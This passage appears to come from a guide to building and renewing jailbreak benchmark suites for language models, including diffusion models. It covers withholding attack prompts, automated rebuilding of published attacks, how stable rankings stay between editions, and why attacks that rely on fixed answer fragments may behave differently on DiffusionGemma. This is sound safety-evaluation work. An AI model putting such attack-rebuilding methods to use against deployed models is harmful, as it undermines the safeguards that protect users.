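Most of an audit can be done without the prompts, so builders can publish the request categories, the mechanisms, the models used, the budgets and the crossed table, and let independent reviewers examine the prompts under agreed conditions. Builders should be especially careful with working attacks on open-weight diffusion models, because a developer cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded.

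A provider may keep the prompts used to test its hosted model, so the suite's builders should treat those prompts as seen and reserve others for the next round.

### Renewing the suite

Automation has made it easier to renew a suite, both by selecting prompts and, with tools such as Jailbreak Foundry, by rebuilding published attacks. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt JBDistill without using any prompt from the first edition. Among ten models, only 4 of the 45 pairs were ranked in a different order in the two editions. When they instead removed the Llama models from the sources, 3 pairs changed order. Users of such a suite can therefore expect fairly stable rankings from one edition to the next, at least for autoregressive models.

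A fixed schedule, such as a new edition every six months, keeps builders from waiting until scores have fallen close to zero. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release and to revise the set of attacks from time to time. A suite for several architectures also needs a new edition when a model appears that generates text in a new way. DiffusionGemma, for example, can change a token it has already kept, so attacks that rely on fixed fragments of an answer may work differently on it than on LLaDA. The builders should list the new model's input surfaces, add it or a closely related model as a source, and run the whole crossed table again.
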